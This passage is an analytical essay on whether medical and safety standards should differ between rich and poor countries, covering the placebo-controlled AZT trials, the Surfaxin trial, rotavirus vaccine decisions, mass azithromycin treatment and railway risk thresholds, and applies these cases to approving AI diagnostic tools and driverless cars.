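American agencies, other governments and the United Nations' AIDS programme therefore paid for trials of shorter courses, as *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998) recounts. The trials included more than 12,000 women in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In all but one trial, some women received a placebo.

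The first result came from Thailand in February 1998. Women there took AZT tablets only in the last weeks of pregnancy and during labour, and fed their babies formula. The infection rate among the babies was 9.4%, compared with 18.9% on placebo. In Ivory Coast, where mothers breastfed, a similar course cut the share of babies infected by three months of age from about 25% to 16%. The short course cost about 50 dollars, according to The New York Review of Books.

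A weaker treatment can do more good than a stronger one when money is scarce. With 80,000 dollars, a health service could give 100 women the long course and prevent about 17 infections. For the same amount, it could give 1,600 women the short course and, at the Thai rates, prevent about 152. This calculation uses rates from different groups of women and omits the cost of running clinics, but the gap is nearly ninefold.

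### The case against the placebo

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, warned the US health secretary that as many as 1,002 babies in nine American-funded trials would die of infections that AZT could have prevented. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, who worked for the group, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 1997 that women in poor countries went without AZT because of its price, not because doctors had weighed the evidence and decided against it. They wanted researchers to compare the short course of AZT with the long one, and pointed to evidence that a short course would probably work better than a placebo.

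National health services could not afford the long course, but the trials' sponsors may have been able to. Landes (2005), in *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, observes that supporters of the placebo argued that the sponsors did not need to provide the long course because the women would have received nothing anyway, rather than that the sponsors were unable to. Providing the long course to 6,000 women would have cost about 4.8 million dollars.

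In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (1997), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, Marcia Angell based her objection on *equipoise*, the condition that researchers have no good reason to think one group in a trial is getting better treatment than another. Researchers who do have such a reason are knowingly giving some patients inferior care. AZT had already been shown to work, so Angell considered a placebo unacceptable. She cited the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, which entitled every patient to the best proven treatment. She warned that replacing "best" with "local" would let researchers run studies on poor people that the researchers' own countries would never allow.

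Angell compared the AZT trials to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched 412 poor Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 without treating them, even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of Tuskegee had said that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway and that the knowledge was valuable, especially for people like them. Angell heard the same two excuses for the AZT trials. The first is weak because it would justify almost any neglect that already exists. But the Tuskegee researchers deceived the men and were not testing a treatment, whereas the AZT researchers were looking for one that the women's own countries could use.

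Angell thought some placebo trials in poor countries could be justified. The same issue carried a Ugandan trial of drugs to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV, in which some participants received a placebo. She thought this defensible if doctors had really doubted that the drugs would work in such patients, but she rejected the other defence, that no prevention was the local standard of care.

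### The defence

Harold Varmus and David Satcher ran the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the two American agencies behind many of the trials. They replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997) that the long course cost up to 600 times what some African countries spent on health per person. They argued that those countries needed to know whether the short course was safe and better than no treatment, which was the existing standard there. A placebo group, they said, would give a definite answer in the place where doctors would use the treatment.

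A comparison with the long course might not show whether the short course was better than nothing. Suppose 15% of babies became infected on the short course and 8% on the long one. Health officials would learn that the short course was worse, but they would need to know the infection rate without treatment to tell whether it helped at all. That rate varied widely. Msamanga and Fawzi give a range of 30 to 45% in African studies and 7 to 30% in European and American ones.

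A trial with a placebo also needs fewer women. A standard formula for the number in each group is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *d*²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the infection rates that researchers expect in the two groups, and *d* is the difference they want to detect or rule out. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of success at the usual level of statistical significance. If researchers expect infection rates of 25% on placebo and 12.5% on the short course, they need about 150 women in each group. To show that the short course is at most 4 percentage points worse than the long one, when both really have a rate of 8%, they need about 720 in each group. A larger trial takes longer, and during an epidemic more babies outside the trial are infected while it runs.

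Varmus and Satcher also quoted Edward Mbidde, who chaired the AIDS research committee of the Uganda Cancer Institute. Mbidde wrote that these were Ugandan studies, by Ugandans, for the good of their own people. Carel IJsselmuiden, a critic of the trials, answered that Americans had carried out the Tuskegee study on Americans. He was right that researchers can exploit their compatriots. In a second letter, Mbidde made the better argument that the research addressed one of Uganda's health priorities and that a national ethics committee had approved it.

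London points out that Angell's principle forbids even the trial that Lurie and Wolfe wanted. If researchers may not give a woman a placebo because the long course is better, they may not give her a short course that is probably worse than the long one either. The principle would also stop Ugandan scientists from ever testing a cheaper treatment likely to fall short of the world's best, so their country would have to wait until it grew richer or the price of the best treatment came down.

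One team in Thailand ran a trial without a placebo, although according to Angell, the National Institutes of Health had pressed its leader, Marc Lallemant, to include one. The researchers gave AZT to all 1,437 women, in four combinations of longer and shorter courses for mother and baby. They stopped the shortest early because 10.5% of the babies became infected, compared with 4.1% on the longest. In *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials* (2000), Public Citizen welcomed the result as proof that the other researchers could have managed without placebos. The trial does show that such a design was possible, but the evidence that even the shortest course was much better than nothing came partly from the earlier Thai trial of 397 women, which found an infection rate of 18.9% on placebo.

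### Care in fact and care in principle

London thinks the two sides mixed up two questions. One is whether to look at local care or at care in the world's best hospitals. The other is whether to look at what patients actually get (he calls this the *de facto* standard) or at what informed experts judge they should get (the *de jure* standard). The answers combine into four possible standards of care.

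| Standard | What the control group should get | AZT placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Local de facto | What patients there would get without the trial | Allowed |
| Global de facto | What patients get in the best hospitals anywhere | Forbidden |
| Global de jure | What experts in those hospitals judge best | Forbidden |
| Local de jure | The best care the local health system could attain and sustain | Allowed only where the long course is out of reach |

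Varmus and Satcher relied on the local de facto standard and Angell on the global de jure one. London defends the local de jure standard, which hardly anyone considered at the time. On his view, researchers could use a placebo in a country that met two conditions. First, even with a fairer share of the world's resources, the country could not have provided the long course in the near future without neglecting more urgent needs. Second, it was ready to introduce the short course if the trial succeeded. If a country with better clinics and cleaner water could have provided the long course, researchers there should have tested the short course against it. Under the same principle, a placebo trial could therefore be right in one country and wrong in another.

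London's view is close to Benatar's view that standards should be achievable, but Benatar wanted researchers to provide better care that only the study could provide, while London allows this but does not think they have a duty to do it. London worries that regularly giving participants better care would use up resources that others need and make the results less useful to local doctors. On the AZT trials, Benatar's view puts more pressure on the sponsors, who could probably have paid for the long course. The advantage of London's view is that, under it, researchers would answer the question the country faces.

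The two local standards differ when people go without care that their country could provide. Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016), in *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants*, criticise a trial in Mumbai that tested a cheap way to screen women for cervical cancer. The trial began in 1997 and followed women until 2015, and one group received no screening. Srinivasan and colleagues say many studies had already confirmed that the method worked. If so, and if the city could have afforded the screening, the unscreened women's care fell below the local de jure standard, even though it was the usual local care. Defenders can reply that the trial measured deaths from cancer, and that a test that finds disease doesn't always save lives.

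Local care sometimes falls below the recommended standard less because of poverty than because doctors are cautious. Primaquine prevents relapses of one kind of malaria, but it can destroy red blood cells in people with a certain enzyme deficiency. National guidelines in Indonesia and Vietnam recommend it, yet many clinicians there do not prescribe it. *The ethics of using placebo in randomised controlled trials* (Cheah, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2018) defends a trial with a placebo group partly on the ground that actual care in most affected places doesn't include the drug. This de facto argument is weak because primaquine is cheap and widely available. The paper's better argument is that experts were unsure how well the standard 14-day course worked in different places. The trial also limited harm by treating every relapse immediately and removing patients after three or four relapses.

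A strict global standard of care can block trials that would save lives. In Gadchiroli, a poor rural district of India, researchers trained village health workers to treat newborns at home, with antibiotics for serious infections. They compared 39 villages that had the programme with 47 that had only the usual services. Kelley and Rubens (2010), in *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)*, report a 72% fall in newborn deaths. Critics objected to the control villages, but the best proven treatment in the world was neonatal intensive care, which the district could not provide. Kelley and Rubens argue that no committee could have approved the trial under a strict reading of the Declaration of Helsinki.

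### Surfaxin

In 2001 an American company, Discovery Laboratories, proposed a trial of Surfaxin, a drug for premature babies whose lungs lack the natural substance that helps them take in air. Doctors in rich countries already had about half a dozen such drugs, which saved many lives. The company planned to run the trial in poor Latin American communities where babies had access to none of them. It would modernise the intensive care units, then give Surfaxin to half of the babies and a placebo to the other half, who would number about 325 dangerously ill newborns.

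Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration thought everyone in the trial would gain, because all the babies would get better hospital care and half would also get a drug. If critics forced the company to move the trial to a rich country, the Latin American babies would get neither. This is the benefit argument from the previous section, and the local de facto standard fully supports it.

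London rejects the Surfaxin trial because it was not designed to serve the communities that hosted it, a reason that has little to do with the control group. Discovery Laboratories wanted quick evidence so that it could sell Surfaxin in rich countries, whereas the AZT researchers wanted to find a treatment that poor countries could use. The company had not agreed to make the drug available in the communities that tested it, and Surfaxin was no better suited to poor hospitals than the existing drugs. Those hospitals lacked money and equipment, and a comparison with placebo would not help with either. A placebo might even have met the local de jure standard, if the hospitals could not sustain any of these drugs, but the trial would still have used the babies to answer a question that mattered to the company rather than to their communities.

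Temple's argument also depended on a prediction about what the company would do if it could not use a placebo. In fact, the company later tested Surfaxin against existing drugs, in Latin American as well as European hospitals. One case doesn't show how companies usually respond, but here refusing the placebo trial led the company to offer a better one. This corresponds to the possibility, in the worked example about driverless cars, that a maker barred from selling Y will send X instead.

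### How the written rules changed

From 1975 the Declaration of Helsinki entitled every patient in a study to the "best proven" method, without specifying whether that meant the best in the country or the best in the world. The 2000 revision allowed a placebo only "where no proven prophylactic, diagnostic or therapeutic method exists". If this meant that no such method existed anywhere in the world, the rule would have excluded the placebo groups in the AZT trials.

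In 2002 the World Medical Association added a note of clarification, which it kept in the 2004 text. The note permitted a placebo despite a proven treatment if researchers had "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons", or if the condition was minor and the placebo added no risk of serious or irreversible harm. Either ground was enough, so a good scientific reason could justify a placebo even when the disease was fatal. London writes that many people saw the note as a bombshell because it seemed to contradict the rule it was supposed to clarify.

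The association changed the "or" to "and" in 2008. Under the 2013 text, researchers who want to use a placebo, or anything less effective than the best proven treatment, need a compelling scientific reason. Participants must also face no "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" from not receiving the best proven treatment. The 2024 revision keeps both conditions. If the long course counts as the best proven treatment, these conditions clearly rule out the AZT placebos, because HIV was deadly. But the declaration still doesn't specify where a treatment has to be the best, so supporters of London's standard can argue that a treatment no local clinic could deliver doesn't count.

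The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which prepares its guidelines with WHO, is more open about this difficulty. Its 2016 guidelines allow a placebo when there is "no established effective intervention". Otherwise researchers need compelling scientific reasons, and withholding the treatment must add no more than "a minor increase above minimal risk". In its commentary, CIOMS discusses trials like those of short-course AZT, in which a country looks for a treatment it can afford although a better one exists elsewhere. It acknowledges that people disagree about the right control group and leaves much to the judgement of ethics committees. The 2002 guidelines required research to respond to a community's health "needs and the priorities", but the 2016 version requires only "needs or priorities", a change that matters for trials like Surfaxin's. London thinks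 a study may now qualify by addressing a disease that exists in a community, even if the disease isn't a priority there.

Other authorities are more permissive than Helsinki. According to Landes, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, would give control groups a universal standard of care where appropriate, and otherwise at least the best treatment available in the national public health system. Where that system offered pregnant women nothing against HIV, this minimum would have required no treatment for the control group. *The Essential Role of Data and Safety Monitoring Boards* (2021) describes placebos as acceptable when the research serves local priorities, has a compelling scientific reason, and is valuable enough to justify the risk. These conditions set no fixed limit on risk, so important research could justify a serious risk.

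### From a trial to a deployment

Angell's central objection mostly doesn't apply when a regulator decides whether to let people use an AI system. The AZT researchers had a proven drug and gave some women a placebo for the sake of the experiment. A company that offers a diagnostic tool to a clinic without doctors gives patients something they did not have, and withholds nothing for an experiment. The objection does apply if the company chooses not to supply a better version that it could provide, or if a hospital uses the tool to replace clinicians who do the job well. It also applies in full to trials of AI tools, such as the Kenyan one described below, in which some patients see clinicians who work without the tool. Withholding the tool from those patients is easy to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, but becomes harder to defend with each trial that finds a benefit.

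The scientific case for a placebo doesn't apply to AI deployment, because a deployment doesn't need an untreated group. But both sides in the AZT dispute, including Angell, Lurie and Wolfe, accepted that poor countries should look for a treatment that was cheaper than the best in the world and perhaps less effective. If that was right for AZT, it is hard to see why a regulator should refuse every AI system that falls short of the best human care anywhere.

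London's objection to the de facto standard also holds, and it counts against a threshold set at average local performance. In the invented clinic, if the country could afford the training, the right comparison is a clinician who follows the guidelines and has 70 deaths per 1,000 patients. If the country can't afford the training for some years, an AI tool with 100 deaths per 1,000 is better than anything else it could sustain. But once that tool is in use, the next one has to match its death rate. A threshold based on attainable care therefore gets stricter as technology improves, unlike one based on a fixed record of human performance.

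The objection to the Surfaxin trial also applies to companies that use poor countries as test sites for AI. Suppose a company tests its driverless car in country C because permission is easy to get there, then uses the data to win approval in country A, where it plans to sell the car. People in C would bear the early risks for the benefit of passengers elsewhere. The objection is much weaker when the company really intends to serve C.

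Trials also have protections that a deployment may lack. Participants give consent, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and independent monitors can stop the study early, as they did in the 1994 AZT trial. Even so, Angell thought consent and review were too weak to protect patients on their own. An argument that justifies a lower standard for a few hundred volunteers over two years is therefore a poor precedent for a system that a whole country may use indefinitely, especially on roads, where pedestrians never agreed to take part.

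The standard of care a country can attain also depends on price, as Lurie and Wolfe complained about AZT. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?*, a contribution to the same debate, argues that both camps focused on trial methods and ignored existing treatments that poor people could not afford. Copying software costs very little, so a software company will find it harder than a builder of intensive care units to claim that its best product is too expensive to provide. But sensors, electricity and staff still cost money, and the best product in a rich country may not be the best in a poor one. London makes this point about drugs, which can be less safe or effective where patients have other illnesses that were absent from the original trials. A diagnostic tool tested only in rich hospitals could fail for the same reason.

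## Vaccines and drugs accepted at different risks in different countries

In the AZT trials, researchers disagreed about what they owed the women who took part. Health authorities face a similar question about whole populations when a finished vaccine or drug has a known side effect and the disease it prevents kills far more children in some countries than in others. They can make the same decision for everyone or let it depend on the dangers that the children receiving the product already face.

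### RotaShield

Rotavirus infects nearly every child by the age of five. It causes diarrhoea and vomiting, and a child who loses too much fluid can die, so survival depends heavily on medical care. In the late 1990s the virus killed only 20 to 40 American children a year, according to the National Academies, though it put about 55,000 in hospital. Worldwide it killed more than half a million children a year.

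The first licensed rotavirus vaccine was RotaShield, made by the American company Wyeth. US health officials recommended it for all infants in 1998, and about 600,000 children received it within nine months. Some of them developed intussusception, in which one part of the intestine slides into the next and blocks it. Doctors can usually reverse the blockage with an enema or surgery, but it can be fatal if untreated. A few cases had appeared in the trials, too few to be statistically significant. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, officials had therefore set up a search for the condition in the national side-effect reporting system. After 15 reports, they suspended vaccination in July 1999, and Wyeth later withdrew the product.

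The first estimate of the risk was 1 in 2,500 vaccinated children. About a year later the best estimate was 1 in 10,000, according to MIT Technology Review.

On the later estimate, RotaShield probably did more good than harm even in the United States. The country has about 4 million births a year, so vaccinating every infant would have caused about 400 blockages and at most about 4 deaths, since fewer than 1% of cases are fatal in rich countries. In trials the vaccine prevented 61 to 91% of severe rotavirus disease. If it had prevented deaths and hospital stays at the same rates, it would have saved 12 to 36 lives a year and kept at least 33,000 children out of hospital. On the first estimate, which officials had when they suspended the vaccine, there would have been 1,600 blockages and up to 16 deaths, so the numbers of lives saved and lost would have been much closer.

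*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (Schwartz, 2012) draws on transcripts of advisory meetings and interviews with six former officials and advisers. It reports that, besides counting harms, officials worried about public confidence in vaccination, which several unrelated controversies had already shaken. This may have been a good reason to withdraw RotaShield in the United States, since parents who lost trust in one vaccine might have refused others that saved more lives. But it concerned American parents, and Schwartz notes that officials foresaw the consequences for other countries without intending them.

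### Why poor countries did not use it

*New Hope for Defeating Rotavirus* (Glass, 2006) describes the choice that poorer countries faced. About 1 child in 200 in the developing world died of rotavirus. A later analysis suggested that the vaccine was safer for the youngest babies, and that giving it only to them might reduce the risk of a blockage to 1 in 30,000. Glass, a specialist in diarrhoeal disease at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), asked whether saving 150 lives for each blockage caused might justify the risk.

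The figure of 150 is 30,000 divided by 200, so it is right only if the vaccine prevents every rotavirus death. A more cautious calculation starts with a million infants, of whom 5,000 would die of rotavirus. Suppose the vaccine prevents half of those deaths and causes blockages at the higher rate of 1 in 10,000. It then saves 2,500 children and causes 100 blockages. If a quarter of the blockages are fatal because hospitals are far away, 25 children die. The vaccine still prevents 100 deaths for each one it causes.

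At a meeting that WHO and the CDC called to discuss the vaccine with policymakers from developing countries, a senior Indian official said it would save 100,000 children in India. But according to Glass, the official expected that after the first blockage he or she would not be forgiven at home for approving a product the Americans had taken off the market. The American decision had become a uniform threshold in practice, although no international body had adopted one and the official believed the decision was wrong for India.

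A better reason for caution was that researchers had little evidence that RotaShield worked in poor countries at the dose Wyeth supplied. Trials meant to test this in Africa and Asia stopped at about the time of a WHO review in 2000, according to *WHO policy development processes for a new vaccine*. Officials who refused the vaccine therefore lacked proof of its benefit, and its withdrawal helped ensure that they never got that proof.

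A government that wanted RotaShield still needed a company to make it. The Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine* reports that Merck turned the vaccine down in the 1980s because rich countries seemed to have no demand for it. Wyeth took it on after Glass and his colleagues calculated that rotavirus cost the United States 1 billion dollars a year in hospital visits and lost work. Because the vaccine was developed for the American market, it was unlikely to stay in production for long without American sales, even if regulators elsewhere approved it.

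### What the wait cost

Two successors, Rotarix and RotaTeq, were licensed in the United States or elsewhere by 2006. WHO waited for trials in Africa and Asia before recommending the vaccines for all children in 2009, ten years after the withdrawal.

The number of preventable deaths in between is uncertain. In *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, Bhan and Green (2011) think the withdrawal was prudent in the United States but that the failure to test and use the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. In a later model, described below, the successor vaccines save about 156,000 lives a year in low- and middle-income countries. Ten years at that rate would be about 1.6 million lives if every country had begun at once. Only about 30 countries had introduced the successors by 2012, so the true number was probably well below that.

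RotaShield's successors were safer. In Mexico and Brazil, Rotarix caused about one extra blockage per 51,000 to 68,000 infants, according to WHO's *Rotavirus vaccines* (2013). To rule out a risk like RotaShield's, the makers had to run trials of more than 60,000 infants each. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* vaccinated people has a side effect, the true risk is probably below 3/*n*. About half the infants in each trial received the vaccine, so if none of them had a blockage, the risk would probably be below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The real trials also had to allow for blockages that occur naturally, but even by this simple rule, a trial of a few thousand infants would have been far too small.

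Poor countries could have used RotaShield until its successors arrived, so the successors' safety does not by itself justify the delay. But *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that RotaShield's disappearance encouraged manufacturers in developing countries to make their own vaccines, and that two Indian products now cost less than a dollar a dose. A cheap RotaShield might have discouraged those manufacturers, though nobody knows.

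The successor rotavirus vaccines also worked less well where children needed them most, preventing 50 to 64% of severe disease in the African and Asian trials, compared with 85 to 95% in earlier trials. WHO recommended them anyway because the baseline risk there was so much higher. Rotavirus killed 474 of every 100,000 young children a year in Afghanistan and fewer than 1 per 100,000 in each of 63 other countries. At those rates, a vaccine that prevents half the deaths in Afghanistan saves far more children per 100,000 than one that prevents nearly all of them in a rich country.

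### Relaxing the age limits

In 2009 WHO advised that infants should start rotavirus vaccination before 15 weeks of age and finish by 32 weeks. Blockages are naturally rare before three months and about ten times as common by six months. If a vaccine multiplies the natural rate by a constant factor, older infants will have more extra cases. The number of deaths it causes is roughly:

deaths caused = *N* × *λ* × (*R* − 1) × *δ*

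*N* is the number of vaccinated infants, *λ* is the natural rate of blockages at that age in the week after a dose, *R* is the factor by which the vaccine multiplies that rate, and *δ* is the share of cases that are fatal. Studies of the new vaccines estimate *R* at about 5.5 after the first dose. The vaccine would then add 0.9 cases per 100,000 infants if the natural rate were 0.2 per 100,000 in that week, and 9 if the rate were 2.

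The age limits made sense where parents bring infants to the clinic on time. In many poor countries infants come late, and a child whose first visit was at 16 weeks got no rotavirus vaccine. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012) used a model of 158 low- and middle-income countries to compare the two policies. With the limits, vaccination would prevent 155,800 rotavirus deaths a year and cause 253 deaths from blockages. Without them, it would prevent 203,000 and cause 547. The table gives the yearly effect of dropping the limits.

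| Group of countries | Extra deaths prevented | Extra deaths caused | Deaths prevented per death caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low child mortality | 4,500 | 18 | 247 |
| Americas, high child mortality | 700 | 2 | 343 |
| Asia, high child mortality | 21,400 | 157 | 133 |
| Africa, high child mortality | 20,600 | 116 | 167 |
| All | 47,200 | 294 | 154 |

The ratios are medians from 2,000 simulations, so they differ slightly from ratios calculated from the other columns. For all countries together, the range was 55 to 318. Patel and colleagues also modelled a pessimistic case, with a less effective vaccine, more natural blockages, more deaths from them and double the relative risk for infants vaccinated late. In that case, the vaccine still prevented 24 deaths for each one it caused.

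Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one could therefore give each caused death about 150 times the weight of one not prevented and still support dropping the limits. System Y, the cheaper driverless car in the invented example, failed at any weight above 1.25 if all its victims would have survived with human drivers. The vaccine also avoids the problem of Y's pedestrians, because the same infants bear the extra risk and gain the protection.

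The model's evidence was weakest for the countries that mattered most, those with high rotavirus mortality. Nobody had data on blockages after vaccination in these countries, or on the risk of vaccinating outside the age limits. Patel and colleagues assumed that a quarter of blockages in Africa and the poorer parts of Asia would be fatal, about twice the rate in a study of nine African countries. That assumption should make the vaccine look worse than it is. But they may have overestimated how many of the children at highest risk would get vaccinated. Strict age limits might also encourage parents to come on time, though probably few parents who come late do so by choice.

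WHO's expert advisers reviewed the model in April 2012 and stopped recommending the limits universally. They supported dropping the limits where the lives saved outweighed the risk, and left the decision to each country. WHO's 2013 position paper still advised giving the first dose as soon as possible after six weeks, but allowed infants who were late to receive the vaccine with their other routine vaccines, up to the age of two. Patel and colleagues excluded rich countries from the analysis because few children there die of either condition and most get their vaccines on time. So a 20-week-old may be eligible in one country and too old in another because death rates and vaccination delays differ, even if both countries value the child equally.

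*Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (2019) updated the calculation for 135 countries. Vaccination without age limits would prevent 74,000 deaths and cause 201, a ratio of 369 to 1. The earlier model's ratio for the equivalent programme was almost the same, at 371 to 1, although the estimated number of lives saved had since fallen by nearly two-thirds.

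### Antibiotics for healthy children

Health workers in Ethiopia gave azithromycin, a common antibiotic, to whole communities to treat trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness, and researchers noticed that fewer children died. The MORDOR trial tested whether the drug reduced child deaths. Researchers randomly assigned communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to azithromycin or a placebo. Health workers gave the assigned treatment twice a year for two years to children from one month to just under five years old, whether or not they were ill.

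Keenan and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2018 that child mortality across Niger, Malawi and Tanzania was 13.5% lower with azithromycin than with a placebo. In Niger, 22.5 of every 1,000 children died each year with the drug and 27.5 with the placebo. The figures were 9.1 and 9.6 in Malawi, and 5.4 and 5.5 in Tanzania. Only the difference in Niger was statistically significant. The drug therefore seemed to save about 5 children per 1,000 each year where baseline mortality was highest and hardly any where it was lowest. However, a small effect was also harder to detect in Malawi and Tanzania because fewer children died there.

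Widespread use of an antibiotic helps resistant bacteria spread. MORDOR researchers found more azithromycin-resistant organisms in samples from children's noses, throats and guts after treatment. Nobody knew how the drug prevented deaths, or how many future patients would die because it no longer worked.

In 2020 WHO advised against universal use of azithromycin in young children. It said countries in sub-Saharan Africa could consider the drug for infants aged 1 to 11 months where more than 60 of every 1,000 babies die before their first birthday, or more than 80 before their fifth. It said those countries should also monitor deaths, side effects and resistance, and strengthen their other child survival programmes. *Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality* (Alasmar, Kong and colleagues, 2022) lists Niger as the only one of the three MORDOR countries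 with high mortality by this standard.

This threshold differs from *r* ≤ *b*, because it sets a minimum for the baseline itself. The reason is that the benefit grows with the baseline while the harm from resistance may not. If the drug prevents a fraction *e* of deaths and resistance eventually costs *h* lives per 1,000 treated children a year, the drug saves lives overall when:

*e* × *b* > *h*

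MORDOR's overall effect gives an *e* of 0.135. If *h* were 1, the drug would be worth giving only where the baseline exceeds about 7.4 deaths per 1,000 children a year, which includes Niger and Malawi but not Tanzania. But *h* is unknown, and one funder told Alasmar and colleagues, "No one can tell me how much resistance is too much." WHO's cut-off is a judgement about where the benefit is large enough to accept an unmeasured risk.

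A country also no longer has a reason to run the programme once its mortality falls below the line. A comparison with *b* alone sets no such end point. One researcher interviewed by Alasmar and colleagues doubted that governments would stop so easily. The right age range is also uncertain. AVENIR, a later trial in Niger, found in 2024 that treating all children under five reduced their mortality by 14%, but found no clear benefit from treating only infants.

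### The "ethical double standard"

Alasmar and colleagues conducted 35 interviews with researchers, funders, ethicists and members of review committees between December 2020 and February 2022. Most were with people connected to seven trials of mass treatment. The idea of an ethical double standard came up throughout the interviews, but people used it to make opposite accusations.

Some thought that giving the drug was itself the double standard. They argued that rich countries would never give antibiotics to every healthy infant in New York or Paris, and would instead deal with the causes of death, such as dirty water and poor clinics. One funder said that poverty kills these children and that no pill exists for it. Others worried that donors liked azithromycin because doses are easy to count, and that the drug would draw attention away from slower improvements.

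Others thought that withholding mass antibiotic treatment was the double standard. Parents in rich countries demand antibiotics for earaches and doctors prescribe them for acne, yet people in the same countries object to giving them to children in Niger who might otherwise die. On this view, the objectors care more about keeping the drug effective for themselves than about African children. Some interviewees considered mass treatment a duty, while others considered it impermissible.

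The second accusation is stronger as a charge of inconsistency. A person who applied the same standard everywhere, *e* × *b* > *h*, would give azithromycin in Niger, refuse it in New York and object to many of the prescriptions for earache. The first accusation is mainly about the missing alternatives, so a test that considers only the drug cannot settle it. One researcher replied that people need both the drug and economic development, because they should not have to go blind while they wait 50 years for development. This argument from benefit works only if the drug doesn't delay development.

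Resistance also makes it harder to say who should decide, because resistant bacteria cross borders and a government that accepts the drug accepts some risk for its neighbours. One ethicist who had advised WHO thought a higher risk was acceptable where child mortality was 25 times that of the ethicist's own country, but felt it was almost wrong for an outsider to have an opinion on how much higher. The interviews do not establish what people in the affected countries want, because about half of those interviewed were researchers, who may favour the treatments they study, and only two were members of the local communities.

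### European assessment of medicines for use elsewhere

The Indian official had only one verdict on RotaShield to go on, and it came from a country with a different disease burden. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union (EU), can supply another. Article 58 of a 2004 EU regulation lets the agency evaluate a medicine that a company intends to sell only outside the EU. The agency now calls this procedure EU-Medicines for all.

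A company submits the same kind of evidence as it would for a European licence. The EMA's committee on human medicines applies its usual standards for manufacturing quality and strength of evidence, but weighs benefits and risks for the people who would use the medicine. WHO takes part in the assessment, and experts and regulators from the countries concerned can join. The committee then issues a scientific opinion, not a licence, and each country's regulator decides whether to allow the medicine.

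The malaria vaccine Mosquirix went through this procedure. In the main trial it prevented roughly half of malaria cases in the first year among children vaccinated at 5 to 17 months, but the protection faded. A European child has almost nothing to gain from the vaccine, but the EMA gave a favourable opinion in 2015 because the benefit outweighed the risk for children in malarial parts of Africa. The trial had found more cases of meningitis among vaccinated children and more deaths among vaccinated girls, which might have been due to chance. WHO therefore asked for pilot programmes, which Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began in 2019. The pilots did not confirm either danger, and WHO recommended the vaccine more widely in 2021.

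Under this procedure, the evidence gets the same scrutiny for everyone, but the balance of benefit and risk depends on the place. Companies have used the procedure for only a small number of products, and a medicine without a European licence may still look second-rate to a minister who fears blame. The opinion gives that minister a document to cite, which the Indian official did not have.

### When a local baseline is good enough to use

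Officials could act on poor data about rotavirus because dropping the vaccine's age limits was expected to save far more children than it killed. If Patel and colleagues had overestimated the lives saved by a factor of ten, the change would still have saved about 15 children for each one it killed. System Y, with 20 deaths against a baseline of 25, would fail if the true baseline were more than a fifth lower, and published estimates of road deaths in low-income countries differ by a factor of two. A regulator with uncertain figures therefore has much better grounds to approve an AI system if it is many times safer than the local baseline than if it is only slightly safer.

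It also helped that doctors knew what harm to look for and when. Blockages from the vaccine cluster in the week after a dose. Researchers can compare that week with other weeks in the same infants' lives (a self-controlled case series), so differences in wealth and health between vaccinated and unvaccinated children don't distort the result. WHO asked countries to measure the natural rate of blockages at selected hospitals and to teach parents and health workers the warning signs. A missed diagnosis by an AI tool is harder to trace, because it may look like the ordinary course of the disease.

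Later monitoring provided some of the evidence missing from the model. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports 1 to 6 extra blockages per 100,000 infants in several high- and middle-income countries, but no significant increase in seven African countries that used Rotarix. The assumption that the vaccine would be as risky in Africa as elsewhere was probably too pessimistic.

WHO told countries not to delay rotavirus vaccination just because they lacked good surveillance. That was sensible when many people died with each month of delay and the known risk was small. It would be poor advice for azithromycin, because its main danger, resistance, may appear years later in people who never took the drug. One ethicist who had served on a trial's safety committee told Alasmar and colleagues that there was no money to monitor resistance properly, so people were tempted to ignore the problem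 and go ahead.

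## How transport safety rules choose what to compare with

Regulators of trains, aircraft and nuclear plants had to choose a basis for comparison long before driverless cars existed. Some compare a new system with what a country already has, while others use one figure for everyone. The newer rules on automated driving mix the two approaches.

### Railways

EN 50126, the European standard for railway safety and reliability, describes several ways to decide how safe a new system must be. One is a French principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which requires the overall risk of a new system to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. This is the relative threshold *r* ≤ *b*, except that each new system becomes part of the baseline that the next one has to match. The threshold therefore gets stricter as railways improve,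 like London's standard of attainable medical care.

Because GAMAB compares overall risk, engineers can trade one danger for another. Suppose an old metro line causes 2 deaths in collisions and 1 at the doors over some distance, and a driverless replacement would cause 0.5 and 2. The total falls from 3 to 2.5, so the new line passes, although deaths at the doors double. GAMAB also gives little help to a city that has never had a metro, because engineers there have to use another city's record and the principle doesn't specify which city's.

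A German principle, *minimum endogenous mortality*, needs no existing railway. It starts from the death rate of the people least likely to die, who in rich countries are children aged 5 to 15. EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new transport system must not add noticeably to it. The usual calculation assumes that each person faces risks from about 20 technical systems and gives each system an equal share:

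0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001

A single system may therefore add no more than 1 death a year per 100,000 people who use it or live with it. The limit is stricter for systems that could kill more than 100 people in one accident.

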